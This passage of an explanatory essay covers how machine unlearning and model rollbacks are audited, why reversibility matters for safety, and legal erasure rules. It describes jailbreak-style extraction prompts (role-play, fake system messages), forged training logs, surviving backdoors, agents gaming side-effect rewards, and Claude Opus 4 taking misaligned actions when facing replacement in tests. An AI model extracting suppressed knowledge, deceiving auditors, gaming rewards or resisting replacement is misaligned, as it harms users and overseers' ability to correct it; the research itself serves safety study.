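Sometimes the files differ although the rollback may be good enough, for example after someone subtracts a merged adapter and rounding leaves a few weights slightly off. The developer then has to compare what the two models do. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, give a formula for comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one, and it works for rollbacks too. If $p$ is the original model, $q$ the restored one, $c$ a prompt and $x$ an answer, the difference is

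$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{q(x\mid c)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c)}\right]$$

The first half uses answers sampled from the original model, and the second half uses answers sampled from the restored one. Konduru's Recoverability Factor uses only the first half, which can miss new behaviour. Suppose the original model gives a dangerous answer once in a million times, the restored model gives it once in twenty, and both otherwise give the same safe answer. The first half is then only 0.05, while the second is 0.49. A developer who has lost the original model can compute only the first half, using saved answers and their probabilities, because the second requires scoring the restored model's answers with the original.

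Any such comparison covers only the inputs tried. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts show no difference, the developer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in a thousand prompts of the same kind would show one. But a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase could remain after the rollback without being noticed, because the phrase would probably not appear in any of the 3,000 prompts.

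### TOFU and forget quality

Researchers who control the training data can check a removal by comparing the model with one that was never trained on the removed data. *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) sets up this comparison with 200 invented authors and 20 questions and answers about each. The researchers fine-tune one model on all 200 authors, then have it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them. They fine-tune a second model on only the remaining authors, and this model shows how the first should behave if the unlearning worked.

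The facts have to be hard to guess, or the second model could answer correctly too. At first, GPT-4 generated fictional authors who were mostly born in the 1970s and wrote books with "tides" and "shadows" in their titles. The researchers then chose each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions in advance, which made the authors more varied.

For each question $q$, the benchmark compares how likely the model finds wrong answers and the right one. This truth ratio is

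$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here the $\hat a_i$ are five wrong answers, $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right one, and $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents put long and short answers on the same scale. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the paraphrase gets 0.4, the ratio is 0.25. A model that doesn't know the answer should have a ratio closer to 1.

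Forget quality is a score for the whole removal. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) defines it as the p-value of a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the truth ratios of the two models. The test compares the share of each model's ratios that fall below every possible cut-off and finds the largest gap between the two shares. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution, so a score near 1 means the test found no evidence of a difference.

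That is weaker than showing that the models are the same, especially with few questions. A test on two forgotten authors has 40 questions. If the largest gap is 5 of those 40, or 12.5 percentage points, the forget quality is 0.919, which looks excellent. With 400 questions, the same 12.5-point gap would give about 0.004, which looks like a clear failure.

The score also depends on the wording of the reference answers. Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent to make an 8-billion-weight Llama model forget two authors. Forget quality rose from about $10^{-21}$ to $10^{-5}$, yet the model still gave some of the forgotten answers word for word. When they replaced the paraphrases with the original answers, the score dropped to $10^{-31}$. A p-value of $10^{-5}$ still fails the test, so the rise is misleading only if it is read as progress. But when Cho and colleagues applied their own two-way formula,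 many unlearned models were further from the never-trained model than they had been before unlearning.

### High scores and leaked answers

Forget quality compares probabilities on plain questions, so it doesn't show whether a determined user can get the answers out. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested both forget quality and resistance to extraction on the same models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU and used four methods to make it unlearn two authors. One method, AltPO, also rewards the model for plausible alternative answers. A second model then wrote prompts to extract the forgotten facts and revised the ones that failed. It used eight approaches, such as asking the model to play a role, claiming a research purpose or disguising the prompt as a system message. A third model scored each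 reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer the reply revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Method | Forget quality | Replies counted as leaks |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The three methods with a forget quality above 0.91 still leaked in about three quarters of trials. The method with the highest forget quality, 0.999, had a leak rate only 12.8 points below that of a model with no unlearning.

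The leak rates are less certain than they look. The study used one fairly small model and 40 questions about two people, and a reply could pass the threshold of 0.2 while revealing little or nothing. One of the researchers read ten replies without seeing the scores and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. In one of the errors, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. The reply scored 0.739, presumably because the rest of the sentence was so similar to the correct answer, so even a much higher threshold would have counted it as a leak. Another reply was correct but scored 0.190, so it did not count as a leak. Overall, the automatic scoring found seven leaks and the researcher found six, but the ten replies were not a random sample.

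More seriously, the study gives no leak rate for a model that never learned about the two authors. Some answers are easy to guess. For example, the study highlights a reply that correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. If the scoring also rewards wrong answers in the right format, a model with no knowledge of the authors might "leak" quite often too. Consistent with this concern, prompts that just asked the model to answer from its training data produced leaks 77.5 to 82.5 percent of the time, so the more elaborate tricks added little.

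The researchers also asked the plain questions in seven other languages, and only 2.95 percent of replies counted as leaks. But this test measured how much the wording of a reply overlapped with the reference answer, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

The study is therefore better evidence about forget quality than about the amount of surviving knowledge. Some leaks were real, since several audited replies repeated invented facts, such as a French literary prize, almost word for word. A model can pass the standard test and still reveal what it was supposed to forget. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), which summarizes the work, also describes a gap between seeming to forget information and resisting its recovery.

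### Why the final weights can't prove a removal

Better tests would help, but Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that no inspection of the final weights could prove that a developer removed someone's data, because training with or without the data can lead to the same weights.

A dishonest developer can fake the deletion of a training document, which Thudi and colleagues call forging. This works because each training step uses only the average gradient of a batch of examples. Suppose a batch has two documents whose gradients for some weight are 2 and 4. Their average is 3, so a batch with gradients of 1 and 5 would move the weight by the same amount. If someone asks for the first document to be deleted, the developer can leave the model alone and change the training log to list the second batch. An auditor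 who repeats the step from the log will still get the right result.

Their proof that such batches exist makes four main assumptions. Training averages over batches, the auditor tolerates some small error because of rounding, all examples come independently from one distribution, and the developer can choose the batch size and keep drawing new examples. The main step is that averages of large batches vary little. If single gradients have variance $\sigma^2$ around their mean $\mu$, then for a batch of $b$ examples with average gradient $\bar g$,

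$$P\left(\lVert\bar g-\mu\rVert\geq\varepsilon\right)\leq\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\sigma^2=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $b=10{,}000$, the right side is 1 percent. The averages of two separate batches are then both within 0.1 of the mean at least 98 percent of the time, in which case they differ by at most 0.2. The developer can meet any tolerance above zero by making the batches larger. In an experiment on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues forged steps with batches of 1,000 images and errors of around one millionth.

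Later work suggests that forging is harder in practice. Suliman and colleagues compared the errors in forged steps with those from honest recomputation. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than honest ones at standard precision, and about 100 times larger in the less precise BF16 format. But replacing one example in a BF16 batch of 100 sometimes produced errors no larger than honest ones, and a typical deletion request concerns a single example. An auditor with different chips also has to allow for larger honest errors, which makes forgeries harder to detect.

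Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how rare suitable replacement data are. Under certain smoothness conditions, the share of possible data points that match a given gradient to within $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the data and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $d-r=10$, that is about one in ten billion. A forger would need very unusual data, which an auditor might notice. The earlier proof keeps the tolerance fixed and lets the batches grow, whereas Dixit and colleagues let the tolerance shrink, so the two results don't contradict each other. Dixit and colleagues' result doesn't help an auditor who sees only the final weights.

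The forging argument matters most for privacy and copyright, where the question is whether the developer used certain data. It matters less for dangerous capabilities, because a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious is just as dangerous to the public whether it learned this from a deleted paper or from another batch with the same average gradient. An auditor can test the weights for the capability directly, although passing the test doesn't prove that the capability is gone.

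### The same data in a different order

An honest developer may want the model that retraining would have produced. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that a large class of unlearning methods cannot reliably produce that model. These "local" methods use only gradients computed on the forget set. Examples include gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term.

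Language models learn in stages, such as general text, then instructions, then safety training. Two models that go through the same stages in different orders can end up with different weights. A local unlearning method doesn't account for the order. Yu and colleagues prove for a simple case that such a method makes the two models diverge, so they cannot both end up close to the same retrained model.

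A model with one weight $\theta$ shows the main step. It should forget that the answer to some question is $y$, and its loss is $(\theta-y)^2$. Gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weight to

$$\theta+0.2\,(\theta-y)$$

If two models start with different weights, the difference between them grows by 20 percent per step, because subtracting one update from the other cancels $y$. Models that start 0.1 apart are 0.62 apart after 10 steps and 3.8 apart after 20. After 20 steps, at least one of them is therefore 1.9 or more away from the retrained model, wherever that model lies.

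The theorem covers linear regression with more weights than data points and two training stages, each of which keeps the weights close to those from the stage before. In this setting, the gap between the models' predictions eventually grows exponentially with the number of gradient-ascent steps. The proof doesn't extend to language models, so Yu and colleagues tested those separately. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets, placing the safety data first, second, third or last, and then had the models unlearn it. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of refusals by 14.9 when the safety data had come first, but only by 2.9 when it had come last.

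If the order of training matters, retraining in a different order also gives a different model, so it seems fairer to compare each unlearned model with one retrained in the same order than to compare them all with a single target. The theorem doesn't rule out success by that standard, but a local method would still lack the information needed to determine which retrained model to match.

The result also does not apply to methods that use a retain set, methods that prepare for unlearning during training, or methods with a formal guarantee that rely on stronger access. This excludes many methods in use, including RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and the method by Rezaei and colleagues, which starts from an old checkpoint. Developers therefore have reason to keep a record of the training history, because the final model and a list of documents to forget may not be enough.

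### What an auditor could ask for

An auditor can ask a developer for several kinds of evidence, and each supports a different claim.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching fingerprints of two weights files | The restored weights are the original ones | Prompts, adapters and other settings |
| A training log that the auditor recomputes | The listed data could have produced this model | Whether the developer forged some steps |
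| Access to the weights | Particular internal tests did or did not find the knowledge | Tests the auditor did not try |
| A relearning test with a stated budget | Retraining with this data and effort recovers at most this much | Attackers with better data or more computing |
| New tests after an update | The earlier result still holds for this version | The next version |

A useful training log contains the checkpoints, the data in each batch and the settings for each step. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so storing a thousand checkpoints takes 140 terabytes. Recomputing a random sample of steps instead of all of them saves work but can miss a forgery. If a developer forged 10 steps out of 100,000, checking 1,000 at random would have about a 10% chance of finding a forged one.

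Thudi and colleagues conclude that auditors should verify the procedure itself, and they suggest cryptographic methods for proving that a computation took place as described. *zkUnlearner* (2025) develops this idea with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove, without revealing the data, that it ran an unlearning procedure. It also includes defences against two known forging attacks. Such a proof shows that the developer followed the procedure, but if the procedure only hides knowledge, the model still has it.

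An auditor who can rerun the whole training process can also test the unlearning procedure. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) train a model many times. In each run, they train on a random half of a set of batches, then apply unlearning to that half, and leave the other half out. The auditor examines the finished model and guesses which batches were used in training. After perfect unlearning, these guesses would be no better than chance.

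The success rate gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, which measures how far unlearning falls short of retraining. No outcome may be more than $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, or the reverse. This factor is about 1.1 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. At $\varepsilon=50$ it is about $5\times10^{21}$, which is too large to guarantee anything. In these tests, the lower bound was very small for methods with a mathematical guarantee and often above 50 for methods without one, including gradient ascent and further training on the retain set.

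This audit can disprove a claim of unlearning but can't prove one, since a better guesser might succeed where the auditor failed. It also requires the initial weights, the order of the data and many training runs. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used image data and Shakespeare's writing. Repeating the pretraining of a large language model that many times would be far too expensive.

For most language models, an auditor can realistically ask for access to the weights. With that access, the auditor can rank the possible answers by probability, look for a single direction that hides them, and run a relearning test. The auditor should specify the test's training data, number of examples and steps, learning rates and computing cost. The auditor should also try several settings and report the best recovery, because an attacker would keep the best result too. For comparison, the same retraining should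 be applied to a model that never learned the material, as in Deeb and Roger's birthday test, or at least to a similar model if no such model exists. The auditor can then make a limited but useful claim, for example that 10,000 training steps on a certain set of papers restored no more than a fifth of the lost accuracy.

The developer and the auditor should agree in advance on what counts as success. Xu and colleagues propose three thresholds, for how much of the target remains, how well the model still works and how much its other behaviour has changed. The model has to meet all three under every kind of access and at every date in the plan. If the auditor skips a test, any claim that depends on it is unsupported. Meeting these thresholds won't fully satisfy the law, though. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that legal rules treat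 data as either deleted or not, while the available checks give only probabilities.

The plan should include later test dates because ordinary fine-tuning after the audit can bring back what a removal suppressed, and so can compressing the model. Cho and colleagues cite work in which merely storing the weights at lower precision revived unlearned knowledge, perhaps because rounding cancelled part of the small change that had hidden it. The auditor should therefore test the exact file that users will run or download, and test again whenever its fingerprint changes. Brief fine-tuning attacks like those of Che and colleagues would let the auditor retest with little compute.

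## Why reversibility is counted as safety

No test can rule out every fault in a changed model, so a developer may discover a problem only after release. Economists have a general argument for preferring reversible choices in such situations.

### What a second chance is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Building destroys the wilderness permanently, but an owner who waits can still build later and may know more by then about what the land is worth. Arrow and Fisher call the extra value of keeping this choice open "quasi-option value". *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) calculates it as how much more the untouched land is worth if the owner will learn more before the next decision than if the owner won't.

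The same reasoning applies to models. Suppose a change to a model brings a benefit of 10 units in its first month. In the second month, it has an 80 percent chance of bringing another 10 and a 20 percent chance of causing a loss of 30. At the end of the first month, the developer finds out which will happen. An unchanged model is worth 0.

| Choice | First month | Second month, on average | Total |
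|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent change now | 10 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 | 12 |
| Reversible change now | 10 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 18 |
| Wait a month, then decide | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The reversible change is worth 6 units more than the permanent one because it avoids a 20 percent chance of losing 30 units. The developer should therefore prefer a reversible method even if it works a little worse, as long as the difference is less than 6 units. Bad side effects from a steering vector could easily make the difference larger than that.

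The permanent change is still better than waiting, by 12 to 8. Waiting would be better only if the first month's benefit were below 6. As Arrow and Fisher argued in a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, irreversibility counts against an action but does not rule it out.

Reversibility also comes in degrees. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* defines it as the inverse of the direct cost of returning to the earlier state. If undoing the change cost 5 units, the developer would bear that cost one time in five, which would reduce the advantage from 6 units to 5. A cost of 30 units would eliminate the advantage.

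### When the advantage disappears

The advantage in this example is the product of three numbers:

$$\text{advantage}=p\times q\times L$$

Being able to reverse a change lowers the expected loss by $pqL$, where $p$ is the chance that the change turns out badly, $q$ is the chance that the developer then notices and reverses it in time, and $L$ is the loss that reversal avoids. With $p=0.2$, $q=1$ and $L=30$, the expected loss falls by 6.

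If the developer learns nothing, $q$ is zero. The second month looks slightly profitable on average, so the developer leaves the change in place, and the reversible change is worth the same 12 units as the permanent one. The OECD handbook chapter *Quasi-option value* likewise notes that delay gains nothing if more information can't resolve the uncertainty. A backdoor whose trigger nobody finds is one example.

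The advantage also disappears if all the harm comes before the reversal. Suppose a bad change does all 30 units of its damage in the first month. The permanent and reversible changes are then both worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10. This is a particular problem for AI agents, which act on the world as well as answering questions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an operator can always roll back an agent's context, the text it is working from, but can only partly roll back what it has done outside. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set a strict standard for fully restoring what an agent has changed. Someone must have recorded the earlier state completely, the person responsible must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state.

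Even a developer who learns of a fault in time may not act on it. Customers may have come to rely on the changed model, or the team that could reverse the change may be busy. If the developer reverses only half of the bad changes in time, the advantage in the example falls from 6 units to 3.

Sometimes a developer can learn about a change only by releasing it. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for acting, but add that the amount of action needed to learn also matters. If a brief trial with 1 percent of users can reveal a bad change, the expected loss when the harm comes first drops from 6 units to 0.06. Reversibility therefore works best with gradual release.

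Option value may also be small compared with ordinary costs and benefits. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, where option value justified conserving more forest but mattered considerably less than valuing the forest's other benefits correctly. Similarly, what a change to a model does while it is in place may matter more than how easily the developer can remove it.

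### Irreversible changes and harmful ones

AI researchers have tried using reversibility to measure the needless damage that software agents cause while carrying out a task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) studies agents whose reward for the task is reduced by a penalty for their effects on their surroundings. A simple version of the penalty depends on whether the agent can still return things to how they were. But any irreversible action then receives the maximum penalty, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no higher than for breaking one. A Future of Life Institute summary of the paper gives the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette, and could then do any other irreversible damage without further penalty.

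Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure that also counts how many possibilities the agent has closed off. Let $R(x;s)$ be 1 if the agent can reach state $s$ from state $x$, and 0 if it can't. The penalty for being in state $x$ instead of a baseline state $x'$ is

$$d=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\left(R(x';s)-R(x;s),\,0\right)$$

where $S$ is the set of all states. Suppose a room has three vases, each whole or broken, which makes eight possible states. With all three whole, the agent can still reach all eight. Breaking one vase leaves four within reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all three leaves one, for a penalty of 0.875. The simple penalty would be 1 in both cases.

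In one experiment, an agent had to move a box to reach its goal. The shorter route pushed the box into a corner, where it stayed stuck. The longer route left the box movable, but the agent couldn't restore its exact starting position. The simple penalty was therefore the same for both routes, and the agent took the harmful one. With the new measure, it almost always took the safer one.

Other experiments showed that an incentive to preserve or restore an earlier state can itself cause trouble. In one, a conveyor belt carried a plate of sushi towards a hungry person. When researchers penalised agents for departing from the starting state, some took the sushi away, because eating it would have been irreversible. In another, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. When researchers penalised differences from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, some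 agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, where it broke.

Counting lost possibilities doesn't show which ones matter, though. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the weight of its waste. The system may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna agreed that a useful measure of impact probably has to depend on human values.

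A method for changing models can be rated for reversibility without considering how bad the change could be, but a rating of safety would have to consider both. Ostermann and colleagues' table gives full fine-tuning a minus for reversibility whether it corrects a model's spelling or destroys its refusals. It gives steering a plus even if the vector makes the model help with weapons until someone switches it off.

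### Assumptions about the undo button

The two-month example assumed that the earlier model was harmless. Suppose it had a fault that caused 40 units of harm a month, and the change fixed it. Going back would then be worse than keeping even a bad change, which causes 30. Lindner and colleagues raise the same problem for agents, since a system that is driving a car on a motorway can't safely do nothing. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that the baseline need not be safe, because it only represents what happens by default, and the agent did not cause the bad outcomes that would have occurred anyway. This is reasonable for judging an agent's side effects, but a developer is responsible for the old model as well as the new one. If users have discovered a jailbreak since the last update, rolling back may reopen it, so the developer should test the old version again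 before restoring it.

Reversibility also helps only if the person who controls it is trustworthy. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, asks them not to undermine legitimate human correction. But it warns that an AI that always submitted to control would be dangerous, because its good behaviour would depend on the aims of the people in charge. It also says that Claude need not obey someone who has merely gained control of its weights.

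A checkpoint or a steering vector has no such protection. An engineer who can switch off a faulty vector in seconds can switch off a safeguard just as quickly, and so can a thief with the same access. Waghmare and Sufi require that one person be able to restore the earlier state without help, which is useful after an honest mistake but removes a check on dishonest people. A developer could let any engineer turn off a new feature but require two people to turn off a safeguard.

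Easy reversal may also make people careless. Waghmare and Sufi built a system that sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes of reversibility. By default, it requires a person's approval for actions in the three least reversible classes and adds no approval step for the other two, so an action wrongly labeled as easy to undo may escape review. Sufi checked the labels of 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and rated 67 less reversible than their labels and only six more reversible. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about what counts as an effect, so this isn't an error rate. But a separate test found that the system had wrongly labeled saving a version of code in Git, a common programming tool, as fully restorable. The documented undo command did not restore everything if a merge was in progress.

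In the earlier example, carelessness could cancel the advantage of reversibility. Suppose a developer tests a reversible change less thoroughly, which raises the chance of a bad result from 20 to 50 percent, and then reverses only half of the bad changes in time. The reversible change is worth 10 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 units, less than the 12 units of a carefully tested permanent change. These numbers are invented and aren't evidence that developers behave this way. But a company that relies on rollback should still test each change as thoroughly as if it were permanent.

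### When the law requires erasure

Being able to return to an earlier model can be a problem when data must be erased. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay in certain cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data, processed them unlawfully, or relied only on consent that the person has since withdrawn. The article makes exceptions, for instance for freedom of expression and legal claims. It doesn't mention AI models, so whether it covers a model's weights depends on whether they count as containing personal data.

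Barez and colleagues argue that deleting someone's details from a database is not enough, because a model may have memorised them during training, and the developer or even other users may be able to reconstruct them. They consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, since the developer has to remove particular data points rather than a broad ability. But a developer who keeps a checkpoint from before the unlearning has not fully erased the data, even if nobody ever loads it.

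US regulators have gone further and required a company to destroy models. In January 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint against Everalbum, the maker of the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had told users it would apply face recognition only if they turned the feature on, but had activated it automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union. It also alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts, but had kept them indefinitely.

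The FTC later voted four to none to finalise a settlement requiring Everalbum to delete those photos and videos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed using its users' uploads. A commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation (2021) quotes the order's definition, which covers "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from Ever's users.

That definition depends on how the company made a model, not on what information the model retains, so even perfect unlearning would not have been enough. Restoring a checkpoint would not have helped either, unless it was saved before the company used the data. The definition doesn't cover those earlier checkpoints, so a company with good training records might lose less of its work. Regulators also don't have to test a model for retained information, but they still can't easily confirm that a company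 has deleted every copy.

### Limits on abilities and changes to values

Dangerous abilities raise a similar problem, since a safeguard fails if an attacker can reverse it. Siddiqui and colleagues, who treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment, write that one weakness of training-based safeguards is that further changes to the weights can undo them. Ostermann and colleagues list easy reversal as a strength of steering, but they have operators in mind, not attackers.

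Siddiqui and colleagues separate capability control from alignment because alignment depends on context. An answer that suits a chemistry lesson may be unethical or illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control sets limits that hold in every context. For example, a model should never give detailed instructions for making a human pathogen deadlier, whatever reason the user offers.

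Whether a change should be reversible therefore depends on its goal. Developers need to be able to revise a model's values, because they will sometimes misjudge what people want from it or find that a rule which works in one setting does harm in another. Option value, the benefit of keeping later choices open, is a good argument for making these changes reversible. A limit on a dangerous ability, however, has to be hard to undo, because some people will want to remove it.

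One objection is that a perfectly aligned model would need no separate limits, because it would refuse harmful requests by itself. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that attackers can still mislead it about the context, so developers need a backstop. Another objection is that knowledge in large models is too interconnected for developers to remove a dangerous ability without damaging useful ones. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making the knowledge harder to recover would stop most realistic attackers, who have limited resources. Researchers have restored unlearned knowledge with little effort, so this reply is more convincing as a goal for future methods than as a description of current ones.

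The distinction also doesn't mean that developers should be unable to undo a limit. Knowledge of virology helps people make vaccines as well as weapons, as Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge, so a developer may later decide that a limit was too strict. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, a filter on requests and answers works fairly well, because the developer can adjust it in an afternoon and users can't switch it off, although they may find ways around it. Users of open-weight models can remove such a filter, so for those models Siddiqui and colleagues prefer to control the training data.

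### Keeping retired models

Option value also gives developers a reason to keep models they no longer offer. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It described this as a cheap first step that avoids "irreversibly closing any doors".

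Anthropic gave four reasons for concern about retiring models. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, and researchers can still learn from old models. Retirement also poses a safety risk, because some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but took misaligned actions when it had no other option. The last reason, which the company calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

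A company can keep a model's weights without letting customers use the model. Anthropic says the cost of offering models to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, to developers. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it is not promising to do the same for every model.

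Anthropic has promised to keep the weights, but according to its constitution, it may still delete them in extreme cases, such as when the law requires it. An order like the one against Everalbum would presumably be such a case.
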